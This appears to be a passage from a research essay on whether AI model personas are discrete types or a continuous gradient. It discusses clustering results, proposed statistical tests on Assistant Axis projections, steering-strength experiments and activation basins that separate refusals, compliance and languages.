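*How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) raises a similar doubt. It sorts posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, into five archetypes, including the Existentialist and the Self-Modder. The silhouette score was 0.62, about the same as for points spread evenly along a line and cut into two groups. Each archetype's attributes were closer in meaning to its own cluster than to the others, but that is also true of slices of a continuous gradient.

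### Tests for a discrete persona

If personas are types, the distribution of projections from a broad sample of conversations should have two or more peaks. No study appears to have tested this, but Lu and colleagues have suitable data in the 18,777 responses, from a public set of chats, that they used to measure how much variance their components explain. Researchers could project each response onto the Assistant Axis and apply the dip test. The test would not be circular, because the axis comes from separate role-play data.

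A dataset with many coding requests and many emotional conversations could have two peaks without two personas, because the two topics fall at different places on the axis. An analyst should therefore check for peaks within each topic as well. The analyst should also leave out the user's tokens, because the model's projections on them seem to reflect the user more than the model's own persona. When Beckmann and Butlin capped Qwen's activations only while it was writing, its projections while reading the user's messages hardly changed.

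A type should also produce a jump in behaviour under smooth steering, as weekdays do in early layers. This test requires a behaviour that can change by degrees. A model must call itself either Qwen or Alex Carter, so its answer will flip at some point even if its activations change gradually. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) tested traits such as evil and joy, sampling 32 completions per prompt for 12 prompts at each strength. But the judge could only mark a trait as present or absent, so its ratings do not distinguish a mild trait from a strong one.

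Tracking several behaviours at once, such as claimed identity, writing style and willingness to cause harm, would be more informative. If they all changed at the same steering strength, that would be good evidence for a type. Lu and colleagues found instead that new identities appeared with moderate steering and the mystical style only with stronger steering. This suggests a gradient, but the models could also have passed through two or more separate states.

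The closest thing to a jump comes from refusals and languages. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved an activation $x$ around a circle,

$$\gamma(\theta)=\lVert x\rVert\,(\hat x\cos\theta+u\sin\theta),$$

where $\hat x$ is the direction of $x$ and $u$ is a direction at right angles to it. They passed each point through several layers and measured how quickly the output changed with $\theta$. A stretch of slow change is a basin, and a stretch of fast change is a barrier.

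Refusals and compliant answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct fell into different basins. When the team moved only the first token of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer, and its later tokens mostly stayed in that basin, as the idea of basins predicts. The model's next token also switched language from one basin to the other along the direction from English to Chinese.

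Barriers of this kind are too common to identify personas. Finlayson and colleagues found them between randomly chosen pairs of natural activations, so a barrier between two characters would not be unusual. Later layers could also create a barrier where earlier layers have a continuous gradient. Because English, Chinese and Greek each have their own basin, a character who speaks all three languages would occupy at least three basins. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extracts the Assistant Axis separately in many languages and finds that the persona differs between them. Counting basins could therefore split what a user would recognise as one Assistant into several.
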